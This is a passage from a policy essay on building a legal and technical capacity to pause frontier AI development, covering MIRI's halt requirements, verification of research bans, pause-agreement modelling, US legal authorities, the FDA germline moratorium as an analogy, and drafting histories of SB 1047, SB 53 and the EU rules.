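A third interpretation is that the AI laws matter because they start to build the knowledge that a general pause would require. Even a government with full legal authority could not enforce one unless it knew where the large computers were and what they were being used for. In July 2026, according to Perez, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down, which a government can build before deciding whether to use them.

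Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed what a pause option would need. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They distinguished between restrictions on training, on the use of finished models, and on post-training, the further work that adds abilities to a model after the main run. They graded 35 measures by technical readiness. Fifteen received a high grade, meaning that no technological hurdle remained; twelve received a medium grade; and eight received a low grade, meaning that not even a working prototype existed.

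Several of the highly graded measures are already in AI laws or bills, including compute thresholds, mandatory capability reporting, outside evaluations and whistleblower protection. Barnett and colleagues also gave high grades to tracking AI chip shipments and regularly inspecting data centres, but none of the enacted AI laws in the table sets up a chip register or routine inspections. SB 1047 came closest, with its record-keeping duties for cluster operators. The low grades went mostly to measures that build controls into hardware or software, such as chips that report their own location. Most of the halt plans that Barnett and colleagues examined depend on at least some of these low-graded measures. The grades are preliminary judgements made in 2025 by people who favour building the ability to halt, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

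*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a cap on training compute does not pause development, because better data and algorithms continue to improve models below the cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how inspectors could check a ban on research. Under such a ban, companies could still serve their existing models but could not research more capable ones. It would help inspectors that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. If AI systems take over much of that research, the number of human researchers will be a poor measure of how much research is happening.

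Growth in computing power also makes a pause harder to keep the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between rival countries. While everyone respects the pause, the most advanced permitted model stays the same but the supply of chips grows, so a country that cheats can catch up faster. If catching up takes 10^27 operations, a secret cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second needs about 116 days, and one twice as large needs 58. The other country then has less time to notice and respond. In one of Gan's worked examples, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides until month 18.9. The example is not a forecast of how real governments would behave, but it suggests that a pause with no end date, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, would need stronger monitoring every year.

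A halt to chip production would slow this clock. Barnett and colleagues proposed one partly because advanced chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rival states could check fairly easily that the factories had stopped. Christiano had already included computing hardware in the global pause he thought would reduce risk most. No AI law in the table limits chip production. Sanders's separate bill to stop construction of AI data centres comes closest, but it would not stop the factories.

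The counterargument is that arms control has usually developed in stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to a full halt, so that governments could start before they had the political will for the halt itself. On this view, SB 53's reports and the EU's notifications of large training runs are an early stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases its "Compute Pause Button" on a limit to the size of training runs, and the Sanders-Casar bill uses the same kind of limit. Legislators who want a pause can therefore use the same measure of training-run size that companies already use in their reports.

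A government would still need legal authority to impose a pause. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examines older American statutes and lists the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and the export rules among the most promising. It also concludes that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation. An analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, is more doubtful. It argues that the Defense Production Act is unlikely to be a stable basis even for compulsory government review of models, and that courts would probably reject attempts to stretch the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that far. A review is a much smaller imposition than a pause. A new statute would also be challenged in court, and *Governing AI R&D* (2025) urges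 the government to address questions about machine speech, software as expression and accelerated rulemaking before it acts.

### A moratorium in drug law

Under American drug law, the FDA can place a clinical hold on a single trial. Congress has separately blocked a whole class of trials, those that would change the human germline, meaning DNA that children inherit.

In December 2015 Congress added a clause to the FDA's annual funding law. The clause bars the agency from spending money to acknowledge an application for a trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change, and it treats any such application as never received. A company can normally start a drug trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency imposes a hold. For these applications the 30 days never begin, so the trial cannot lawfully start.

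Unlike a clinical hold, the clause does not depend on an FDA finding about a particular trial. It therefore treats careful and reckless laboratories alike and leaves them no accusation to answer at a hearing. The clause also expires with each funding law, so Congress must regularly decide whether to renew the moratorium, a review the Sanders-Casar pause would lack. In 2019, a House subcommittee left the clause out of a draft and the full committee put it back.

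Congress could do this in a sentence or two because drug law already required researchers to apply before testing on people. American AI law has no such step. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models, and developers can start training without official approval. Legislators who want an AI pause therefore have to write the prohibition, the threshold, the inspections and the penalties together, as Sanders and Casar tried to do. China already requires approval in practice before a public launch, so its regulators could hold up a whole class of products without a new law.

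EU law provides part of a pause option. A provider must notify the Commission of a model that will pass 10^25 operations, but it does not have to wait for an answer. An amendment requiring the provider to wait for the Commission's acknowledgement would let the EU stop every large run within its reach at that step. That possibility is the best legal support for treating reporting duties as groundwork for a pause option, although the amendment would also have to narrow the Act's exclusion for research and development before release.

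The germline moratorium does not stop work abroad, and an AI pause would share that limit. In 2016 a baby was born from an embryo that a New York fertility doctor had created with a related technique and transferred to the mother in Mexico, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. The covered class is easier to define in genetics, where an embryo either carries a deliberate heritable change or does not. A compute threshold is nearly as clear on paper, but better algorithms steadily increase what a model below it can do.

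### What the drafting record can show about influence

Company frameworks influenced the wording of SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU Code. The British government's 2023 guidance also took up Anthropic's idea of matching rising levels of risk with stricter responses, which it called "responsible capability scaling". IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* then judged Anthropic's policy against that guidance, and its main recommendation was that companies should define verifiable risk thresholds.

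It is harder to show that the frameworks displaced a pause. The best evidence would be a draft with a pause clause, a later draft with a framework duty in its place, and a document explaining the change. The record contains only parts of this. California deleted SB 1047's limit on starting risky training runs without explaining why, and New York dropped the RAISE Act's deployment ban when it took over SB 53's framework duties. New York may have found its deletion easier because it had a framework law to copy, but the governor could also have vetoed the bill. Both deleted clauses applied to one developer's model at a time, and no draft of either bill contained a moratorium.

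Timing weakens the case further. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and Canada's government introduced its bill in June 2022, before any company had published a framework, and neither text included a general halt to advanced AI. But both texts also predate the 2023 letter, and few people were asking for a halt at the time. China's Interim Measures, which came between the letter and Anthropic's first policy, also lack a halt, though their drafters were mainly concerned with unlawful content.

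The people who designed the frameworks did not offer them as a replacement for law. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. Whether they made it harder depends on what officials would have written without them. Published drafts cannot settle that, but company letters to legislators, staff memoranda and drafters' recollections might. The expert report behind SB 53 left out SB 1047's most divisive provisions, which suggests a wish to avoid another fight at least as much as faith in frameworks. The most direct testimony so far that the frameworks had influence is Leahy and Gabe's 2023 complaint about the people they lobbied, which comes from one side of the argument.
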